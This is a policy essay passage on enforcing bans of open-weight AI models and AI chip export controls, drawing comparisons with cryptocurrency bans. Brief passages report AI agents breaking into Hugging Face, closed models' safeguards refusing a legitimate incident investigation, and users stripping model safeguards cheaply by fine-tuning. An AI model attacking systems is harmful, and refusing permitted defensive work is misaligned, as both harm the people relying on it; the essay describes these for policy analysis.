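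The developer of a hosted model can also watch how people use it. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) points out that every query to a closed model passes through the company's system, where staff can log it and look for suspicious patterns. Developers of downloaded models get no such record. The logs resemble a cryptocurrency exchange's customer records, except that AI developers largely decide for themselves what to look for.

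### Publication and download sites

A government can forbid developers in its own country to publish weights. The United States could stop Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI from releasing more open-weight models. But Chinese companies publish the best ones, so American users would still have a strong substitute. The Chinese government has more power over that supply. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites reports that it was considering export controls on new models. He doubts that it will tolerate the release of ever more powerful models whose safeguards users can easily remove. If both governments stopped publication, the supply of new models would shrink greatly, but people would keep the copies they already had.

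Governments could also enforce a ban through download sites. The largest, Hugging Face, is an American company that a court or regulator could order to remove a model. Users could then turn to foreign sites or copy the files from each other. Internet providers might notice a large transfer without knowing what was in it.

A removal order would also have to cover altered versions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from others. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

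### The hardware a model needs

Getting a copy of a large model is much easier than running it. A model's weights take up roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert to bytes. A common format uses 16 bits per parameter, but people often compress models to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes of memory.

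A typical AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes. Two servers have 1.28 terabytes, slightly too little for Kimi K3, so it needs at least three. At 16 bits it would need nine. The table applies the same calculation to Beam, a Reflection AI model whose size Zhou gives, and to two smaller models of typical sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware needed |
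|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three servers (24 chips) |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | Four chips in one server |
| Mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | A powerful laptop |
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

These are minimums for running a model at a useful speed. Someone who can wait a long time for each answer can keep the weights in slower, cheaper memory.

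The size of the files also slows copying. The AI reporter Tony Peng has said that weights spread around the world "in minutes" after publication. That is true of small models, since a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download 4 gigabytes in about five minutes. Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours on the same connection, though that will hardly deter anyone with the equipment to run it.

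Few individuals own three AI servers, so a ban would push most individuals toward smaller models or rented servers. A company or criminal group with enough money could run Kimi K3 on its own machines, and its electricity use would not easily reveal this. Three servers draw roughly 30 kilowatts, about as much as nine modern bitcoin-mining machines, and Chinese officials have overlooked or tolerated far bigger bitcoin mines.

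### Cloud hosting and business use

Many companies rent servers instead of buying them. Airbnb told House investigators that it ran customized versions of Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarized about 250,000 customer support cases and calls.

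The US government could order American cloud companies to stop offering a banned model. These companies know who their customers are and how those customers pay. A company that sells access to a ready-made copy of the model also processes every query. But a company that only rents out servers may not know which models its customers have installed, so the government would have to require inspections or rely on customers' promises. Customers could also rent servers abroad, where American authorities would have little access to records.

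Most large companies would probably obey a ban, because they have auditors, contracts and employees who might report them, and they can legally use other models. DoorDash, a food delivery platform, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It told the investigators that it could stop using most of them almost immediately, though replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months.

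The two House committees found that no American open-weight model offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. A ban would therefore cost companies money, but few would break the law to save it. They would be like the European traders who lost access to Tether but could still use another dollar stablecoin, so the displacement ratio for large companies should be low.

Smaller firms might be more tempted to hide what they use. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public found out only because an independent developer recognized the underlying model. Anysphere hadn't violated any ban, but the case shows how hard it would be for an inspector to find a Chinese model inside an American product.

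Spending would be just as poor a guide to whether a ban had worked. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing because the weights were free, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much companies use these models. The House Homeland Security Committee accordingly describes much of the current use as hard to track. Nigeria's banking ban and India's 1% tax drove crypto trading away from exchanges that already kept detailed records. A ban on open weights would cause a smaller loss of information, because nobody has collected much about how the models are used.

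Private use on a personal computer is the hardest to control. A government can order a download site to remove the file, but once someone has a copy, only a search of the device or a tip from an acquaintance is likely to reveal it. Most private users would not need a banned model, however, because they could use a legal chatbot for everyday questions, and many would find that easier than installing anything.

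### The argument that a ban would hide the risk

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may reduce what the authorities can see more than it reduces risk. Employees would use banned tools without telling their employers, companies would depend more on foreign cloud services, and demand would move to suppliers that Western regulators cannot reach.

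Much of Gomes's argument concerns poorer countries. Most lack the chips to train an advanced model, so open weights are one of their few ways to run AI under their own control. If richer countries cut off that supply, poorer countries would still want AI and would have to get it from foreign companies or through informal channels.

Gomes also argues that a ban on open weights would miss part of the problem, because users can remove the safeguards of some closed models too. Developers sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers overcame the safeguards of an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

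A ban could also take open models away from law-abiding people who use them for protection, while attackers could keep their copies. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyze the attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to Uren.

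Nigeria's experience supports Gomes on one point, since demand for AI would outlast a ban as demand for dollars did. But American companies could switch to another legal AI model, while Nigerians had no comparable alternative. Displacement should be greater where legal models are too expensive, unavailable or unable to do the work. Those conditions are more likely in the poorer countries Gomes is concerned about than in the United States.

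Gomes's evidence for displacement is weaker than the argument. It includes smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. The survey counts an organization with one such employee the same as one with a thousand, and the tools were mostly public services, not downloaded models. It shows that workplace bans are often broken, but not how much use they prevent.

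The comparison with closed models also leaves out that a company selling fine-tuning can check the training examples, close the customer's account and keep a record of who the customer was. No one can do any of this after someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model.

### The argument that a ban would work

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) disagrees that bans on weights are unenforceable. MacCarthy calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea" and wants to outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models should be held to no higher standard than bans on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments impose even though some people break them.

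The argument depends on two chokepoints. Users generally get weights from a site like Hugging Face and run the larger models on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. If these companies refused to handle a model, it would move to the part of the internet where people sell stolen credit cards and illegal drugs. Ordinary users and companies would avoid it there, even if they could still find it. MacCarthy thinks foreign companies and data centers beyond American jurisdiction are the more serious problem, and wants the United States and China to deal with it together.

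Evidence from other bans supports the prediction for ordinary users. Small customers returned to Indian exchanges after the website block, and Beijing students ignored a free tool for reaching blocked sites. Casual AI users would probably be just as easy to discourage, especially if a legal chatbot could do the same work.

But MacCarthy overstates the case by writing that bad actors "would have to" use a platform or a cloud company. They could get a small model from an acquaintance and run it at home. Determined users, like India's frequent traders, would have a strong incentive to get around a block. American companies also cannot stop a model from circulating in countries where it remains legal.

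The Entity List would be a weak tool for such a ban. It mainly controls what Americans may send to a foreign organization, and Just Security calls it puzzling to apply export controls to something that Americans import. Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM 5.2 model. A rule that named the model and applied to American hosts would affect far more users.

### Differences between a coin and a copied file

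Using a banned open-weight model would be less risky than peer-to-peer cryptocurrency trading, and the authorities would have fewer chances to intervene. Every trade requires a counterparty who may be a thief or an informer, and most payments go through a bank. Nigeria's central bank could order traders' accounts frozen because the traders had to keep using them. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it without dealing with anyone else, so the download may be the only time others could notice.

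On the other hand, a model loses much of its commercial value when better ones appear, whereas a bitcoin bought in 2021 works as well as a new one. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Uren. A user who started six months behind and could not get any new releases would be a year and a half behind a year later.

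Programmers and companies would feel that loss quickly, and many would switch to a legal model. A ban on weights could therefore become more effective over time, whereas Chinese mining recovered in the years after it was banned. But this would happen only if users struggled to get new releases, and a user who can download one version can download the next as long as Moonshot keeps publishing them.

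### The few dangerous users

Most people use AI for ordinary work, but the greatest fear about open-weight models is that a few people might use one to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. These few may respond to a ban quite differently from everyone else, so the average displacement ratio is little help in predicting what they would do.

Suppose a million people use a model. Of these, 900,000 use it through hosts that identify users and report to the authorities, and the rest run it on their own machines. One hundred of the million are dangerous, and 20 of those use the hosts. A ban then closes the hosted services.

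| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| All users on monitored hosts | 900,000 | 0 |
| All users with their own copy | 100,000 | 145,000 |
| Dangerous users on monitored hosts | 20 | 0 |
| Dangerous users with their own copy | 80 | 95 |

In this invented case, only 45,000 of the 900,000 hosted users switch to their own copies, a displacement ratio of 5%. Among the 20 dangerous users who lost the hosted service, 15 switch, a ratio of 75%. The ban looks like a success when measured by total use, which falls by 85.5%, but the total number of dangerous users falls by only 5%, and the authorities can no longer see any of those who remain.

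The proportions are unknown. Some people who fantasize about an attack would give up at the first obstacle, and a ban that stopped even a few of them could be worthwhile. A small model that runs on a laptop may also lack the capabilities a dangerous user wants. Amodei's remark about legitimate businesses is therefore a good reason to expect little from a ban on business use alone, but it is a weaker argument against a ban that also removes the most capable models from download sites and cloud services.

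The risk from a model may not fall much as it becomes outdated, because someone with a fixed harmful goal needs only a model that is good enough for it. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee, which describes the finding, adds that users could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

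The lead that closed models have over open-weight ones gives defenders some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months and argues that this would limit the threat of an AI takeover, because people with better AI could see the danger coming and prepare. The same reasoning applies fairly well to software, since companies can use advanced models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good ones. It applies less well to biology, where Amodei expects even the fastest defense against a new pathogen to take years. If he is right, a ban that delayed access by a few months would do little good unless it also kept dangerous models from being published at all.

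A ban that applied only in the United States would also leave foreign attackers unaffected. Intruders breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October, and public reports cited by the committee describe a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from American clouds would not stop an attacker who had a copy of the model and servers in another country.

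### Testing and licensing

Just Security proposes that the United States admit any model, Chinese or American, that passes safety tests covering hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would instead have a government center run a network of approved auditors. China already requires developers to submit models for review before public release, but the review focuses on political content.

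These proposals would leave most open-weight models legal, including those that Hugging Face and other defenders use, as long as they passed testing. Fewer users would have a reason to hide than under an outright ban. But a government that bans a model for failing a test still has to enforce that ban, using the same chokepoints and leaving the same gaps. Testing also has to come before publication. If Kimi K3 had failed a test in August, the government could have kept it off American clouds but could not have recalled the weights people had downloaded since July 27.

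The United States cannot force a Chinese company to submit a model before publishing it in China, so it would have to offer access to the American market in return. India did this with foreign cryptocurrency exchanges, and Binance registered with the country's financial intelligence unit after the government blocked its website. Moonshot has less to lose from a ban on free downloads than Binance had from losing customers who paid trading fees. That may change, since some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that earns money from American companies has a stronger reason to accept American tests.

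Disclosure rules would be milder than a ban. The House committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. This would give officials some of the information they now lack about business use, and a company could provide it without giving up a model that works well. If officials used the lists mainly to shame companies, as the administration's plan intends, some companies would probably replace their Chinese models, while others would have a new reason to conceal them.

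Gomes also suggests keeping use visible by offering subsidized access to open models on monitored cloud services. This would give users a reason to choose the monitored channel, as a cheap and reliable licensed exchange might for cryptocurrency traders. It would suit researchers and small firms that cannot afford three servers of their own. It would do little about people who want to avoid being watched, who could still run the smaller models at home.

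## Restricting compute: chips, data centers and cloud access

The weights of an AI model fit on a drive, but the chips that train and run it are expensive, and few companies can make them. Restricting compute is therefore more promising than restricting weights. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and the servers that contain them to slow AI development in China. In November 2026 it extended the rules to much of the business of renting such chips to Chinese companies through data centers in other countries.

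These rules require sellers to get a license, which in principle stops short of an outright ban. But until January 2026 the Commerce Department by default refused applications to sell the best chips to China, so the effect was close to a ban.

### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a long trend toward tighter controls, with several reversals.

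| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a license to sell China chips above certain limits on speed and connection bandwidth |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits catch the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| January 2025 | The AI diffusion rule sets up a worldwide licensing system, with compliance due in May |
| April 2025 | Exporters need a license for the H20, Nvidia's newer chip for China |
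| May 2025 | The government says it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | The government allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China, case by case |
| November 2026 | New license requirements cover remote access and five more countries, and the diffusion rule formally ends |

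The diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled some model weights as well as chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the rule, as published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Like Nigeria's licensed exchanges, this was a monitored channel that the government opened after years of refusing to. Few chips have gone through it so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*,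 estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide this compute have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

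The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard for comparison, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several networked to work as one.

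The rule also requires a license to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Equivalence is measured by arithmetic speed, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100. The median estimate is roughly the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

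Epoch AI, a research group, reached that estimate by two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the share of smuggling likely to come to light. For example, if 80% of 100,000 allegedly smuggled chips were real, and 25% of all smuggling came to light, the true total would be 320,000. Epoch AI's median for the share that comes to light is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, which in this example gives totals from 800,000 down to 100,000.

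The second method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells. Chinese law does not forbid reselling these chips, so dealers advertise and reporters can interview them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 dealers. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The agreement between the estimates is somewhat reassuring, though both use some of the same press reports.

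Other estimates cover different periods. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, that is about 1.2 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 is 466,000 chips, with an upper limit of 1.09 million. SemiAnalysis's figure includes another year of data but comes from a private database that the firm sells to investors and companies, so outsiders cannot check it.

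Public trade statistics offer clues to server smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Nanos and colleagues point to a wider gap with Taiwan, where most of the servers originate: China reports importing 75 times the server value that Taiwan reports sending. But China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where they go next, so lawful shipments through a third country also create a gap. The figures also include ordinary servers. Price is a better clue, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

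### The cases behind the estimates

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling servers to China. The Justice Department alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to a company that passed most of them on. In the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million of them to China, in April and May 2025. Grunewald notes that the reported recipient, a Bangkok firm, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to use the servers itself, while all of Thailand has a few hundred.

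The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of the chips at additional warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the alleged total drops from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

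However, *The Information* reported, citing two people who know the Megaspeed executive, that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips through Chinese companies. Some of those chips may already have been counted. This evidence is a weak basis for a national estimate, which Epoch AI acknowledges by giving a wide range.

Most other prosecutions are much smaller. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of chips before the Justice Department broke it up in December 2025. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Grunewald says that in most of these cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has an obvious use for and gets them anyway.

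### Rented chips in other countries

Until the November rule, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips abroad as long as the chips' owner was not headquartered in China. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies could access about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The largest share of this computing power is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with the American company Oracle.

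This is ChinaTalk's least certain figure because it includes a multiplier for data centers nobody has found, and because the four largest American cloud companies all declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. No rule required cloud companies to tell the US government who their users were, so renting compute was an unmonitored channel, even though most of it was legal.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, citing the delay in long-distance communication. A reader objected that this delay is hardly a barrier. That seems right, because the chips that need fast connections to each other are all in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing can start and supervise the run remotely. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

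The United States has much more power over a rented chip than a smuggled one, because the data center renting it out needs new servers, spare parts and loans. Within weeks of the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, banks put related loans on hold and some operators tried to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm had tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled. Large legitimate companies comply quickly, as the European exchanges did when they stopped offering Tether.

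Their Chinese customers will still want compute. The license requirement imposed on the H20 in April 2025 is the nearest precedent. Chinese companies had bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s since the chip's introduction in 2024, or perhaps 45,000 a quarter. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips reached China illegally in the three months after sales stopped, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the quarterly volume of legal sales, but chips were also being smuggled before April, so only part of the illegal trade replaced those sales.

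Some renters could also move to the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

### Weaker chips, Chinese chips and better methods

For several years the easiest response was to buy whatever remained legal, so the 2022 and 2023 rules mainly changed which chips Nvidia and AMD sold. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its standard chips but had slower connections between chips. After the 2023 rule it sold the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. By ChinaTalk's figures, Nvidia and AMD chips that complied with the controls made up about 86% of the foreign compute that China bought lawfully.

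Estimates in H100-equivalents also understate how many people Chinese companies could serve with H20s. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. The H20 has very fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one.

Chinese manufacturers have supplied computing power equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei. It is unclear whether the Chinese chips perform as well in practice as on paper. Chinese production is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

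Developers can also get more from each chip. Gomes argues, correctly, that DeepSeek's R1 model proved that export controls alone cannot prevent capable models. DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 that R1 rivaled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. But Chinese companies had lawfully bought about 116,000 H800s before the 2023 rule, so R1 is weak evidence of what they could do without good chips. Better methods also help American developers, who can apply them to many more chips. A country can use these methods to reach a particular level of ability with fewer chips, but it will find it harder to overtake a rival this way.

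Chinese developers still seem short of compute. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief at *The Information*, thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on (interviewed in Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). The price of smuggled chips supports this. Epoch AI notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer may get only half as many for the same money.

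### How much the controls stopped

ChinaTalk's estimates allow a comparison of all these sources.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
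| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

China seems to have smuggled about as much foreign compute as it bought legally. Under Epoch AI's higher estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the chips inside China, or a fifth if rented chips are also counted.

A separate ChinaTalk article started from what Chinese models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. A partial check comes from a Chinese official, who said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. If the official meant 8-bit, it equals only half as many.

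Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is about 14% of the world total. Smuggling and renting account for most of the difference.

Nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls, so any displacement ratio depends on a guess. The table uses three guesses, all of which assume that Chinese chip production would have been the same, that Chinese companies would have bought the rest lawfully, and that the world total would still have been 20 million.

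| China's assumed share of world compute without controls | Total compute the controls prevented | Smuggling as a share of lost lawful purchases | Smuggling and renting as a share of lost lawful purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 28% | 90% |
| 20% | 29% | 17% | 56% |
| 25% | 43% | 12% | 41% |

With Epoch AI's median, the figures for smuggling alone would be 40%, 25% and 18%. The last column probably overstates displacement, because companies also rent chips abroad for ordinary reasons, such as cheap power or nearby customers. But some Chinese chips exist only because the controls gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, so the second column overstates how much the controls prevented relative to a world in which Huawei sold little.

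Smuggling alone therefore replaced less than half of the lost sales under all three assumptions. Renting, which the United States allowed until November, replaced more than twice as much as smuggling.

### Mining and AI compute compared

China's bitcoin miners survived a ban partly because mining is easy to split across small sites. Each machine makes its own guesses and exchanges very little data with its pool. A machine in a group of a hundred at a small dam therefore earns as much as one in a huge hall.

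When training a large model, by contrast, each chip processes some of the training data and works out how to adjust the model's parameters. The chips then have to combine their adjustments before the next step. For a model the size of Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one full set of adjustments is about a terabyte. The table shows how long it would take to send this data over a single connection, for a run of 10,000 steps.

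| Connection | One exchange | An exchange at every step | An exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home internet, 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 25 years | 19 days |
| Fast line between sites, 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 93 days | 4.5 hours |
| Data center link, 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 2.3 days | 7 minutes |

Data centers are even faster because they use many such links at once. This explains why developers have put thousands of chips close together, with a large power supply, and why a training site should be harder to hide than a mine.

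The last column shows how that could change. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps. It performed as well as ordinary training on small language models. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. Kimi K3 is 280 times larger, so these experiments do not show that anyone could train a leading model this way. Each site must also hold a full working copy of the model. For Beam, that would take about 8 terabytes of memory with a common training method, which is the combined memory of 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But a site of that size would draw only about 125 kilowatts, far less than many bitcoin mines.

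American officials evidently take the possibility seriously, since the November rule combines the compute of linked data centers. How well that works will depend on what counts as a link. Sites that exchange results once a day look much less like a single facility than sites that share every task.

Running a finished model is much more like mining than training one is. Three servers can run a copy of Kimi K3 without any connection to other copies, so a company can serve more people by adding small sites. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be enough for about 27,000 such copies if it were all H100s. The same chips would be less useful for training if they were scattered among buyers. Reporters found many dealers who sold only dozens of chips a month, though one dealer described a single order of 2,000. Nvidia will not service smuggled chips. The alleged Super Micro shipments,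 about 80,000 chips, were large enough for both training and running models.

Jurisdiction is a more important difference than the size of the buildings. China's government banned mining on its own territory, where it could cut off the power, while the United States wants to limit computing in a country whose government wants more of it. A Chinese data center full of smuggled chips may be easy to find, but American inspectors cannot enter it, and its owner has not broken Chinese law by buying the chips. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents that openly name Moonshot as the renter of banned Nvidia servers belonging to a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

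American enforcement therefore depends on controlling the supply of chips. Chips are a better chokepoint than mining machines were for China, because Nvidia dominates the chip market, whereas Chinese authorities let machine makers keep selling for years after the mining ban. But both governments' restrictions also make evasion more profitable. China's ban raised the reward for the miners who remained, and a shortage of chips in China raises their price and the profit from smuggling them.

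### Checking customers

The November rule mostly tries to exclude Chinese companies, but some of its provisions, and several other proposals, would let authorities see who uses compute. ChinaTalk argues for applying a "Know Your Customer" rule, like the one banks follow, to cloud companies, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Cloud providers would verify who their customers are and who owns them. The government could then count Chinese use even if it did not stop it.

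The new rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Because these checks enforce the license requirement, a Chinese customer has a reason to hide behind another company. If the rule only required customers' names, honest customers would have little reason to withhold them. Identity checks still fail when a front company is convincing. Nvidia made Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, an official partner.

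The main objection is privacy. Companies rent servers for confidential work, and foreign customers may not want American officials to know about it. A rule can limit this intrusion by covering only who rents the chips and how many, not what they compute. ChinaTalk, which favors the checks, also wants lawyers to find ways to protect customer data and shield cloud companies from excessive liability. A threshold would also spare most customers from questions, since very few rent anywhere near 760 H100s.

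### Reporting large training runs

A government can instead ask developers to report large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower rate, the 760 H100s allowed by the American rule would take just over a year to reach the European threshold. Ten such sites could reach it in about five and a half weeks if splitting the training between distant sites didn't slow it down, so the research on distributed training matters for both rules.

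Reporting costs little and leaves the activity legal, but it works best with developers who have nothing to hide. Gomes also points out that the threshold misses some of the most dangerous work, such as removing a model's safeguards, which takes very little compute. A government can use reporting to identify who is building powerful new models, but not who is misusing existing ones.

### Checking where chips are

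Location checks address smuggling more directly. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed was a manual location check, and it went badly at first. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but according to Grunewald, two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

A chip could also prove its own rough location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai would be too far away to reply in time to a server in Singapore. The foreign proxy servers that hid Chinese miners would not defeat this check, because a detour makes the reply slower.

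A location check shows where a chip is but not what it computes, which answers part of the privacy objection. Customers may still worry that if a chip can report its location to Washington, the US government could one day control it remotely. Gomes, who prefers hardware checks to limits on open models, lists other difficulties, including civil liberties, the cost of checking so many chips, and older chips that lack the feature. Older chips already in China would keep working even if Nvidia built the feature into its next product. A failed check would prove only that a chip has moved, so the government would still have to block further sales to whoever moved it.

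### The cost of lost sales

Exclusion costs American companies more than monitoring does. Nanos and colleagues estimate the Southeast Asian trade now at risk to be worth about $11 billion in 2026. Data centers in Malaysia and Singapore also serve customers with no connection to China, and they now face delays and paperwork. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones harm American interests.

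Defenders of the controls can reply that customers have few alternatives. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, so it cannot replace the lost supply soon. This argument is stronger for the next two years than for the next ten, because every sale Nvidia loses helps fund a competitor.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls can cause delays but denies that they can determine who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, though, and Chinese developers may release their weights partly because they lack the chips to run the models for all their users. If delay is the aim, a better test is how far behind Chinese models are, though other differences between the two industries also contribute to that gap.
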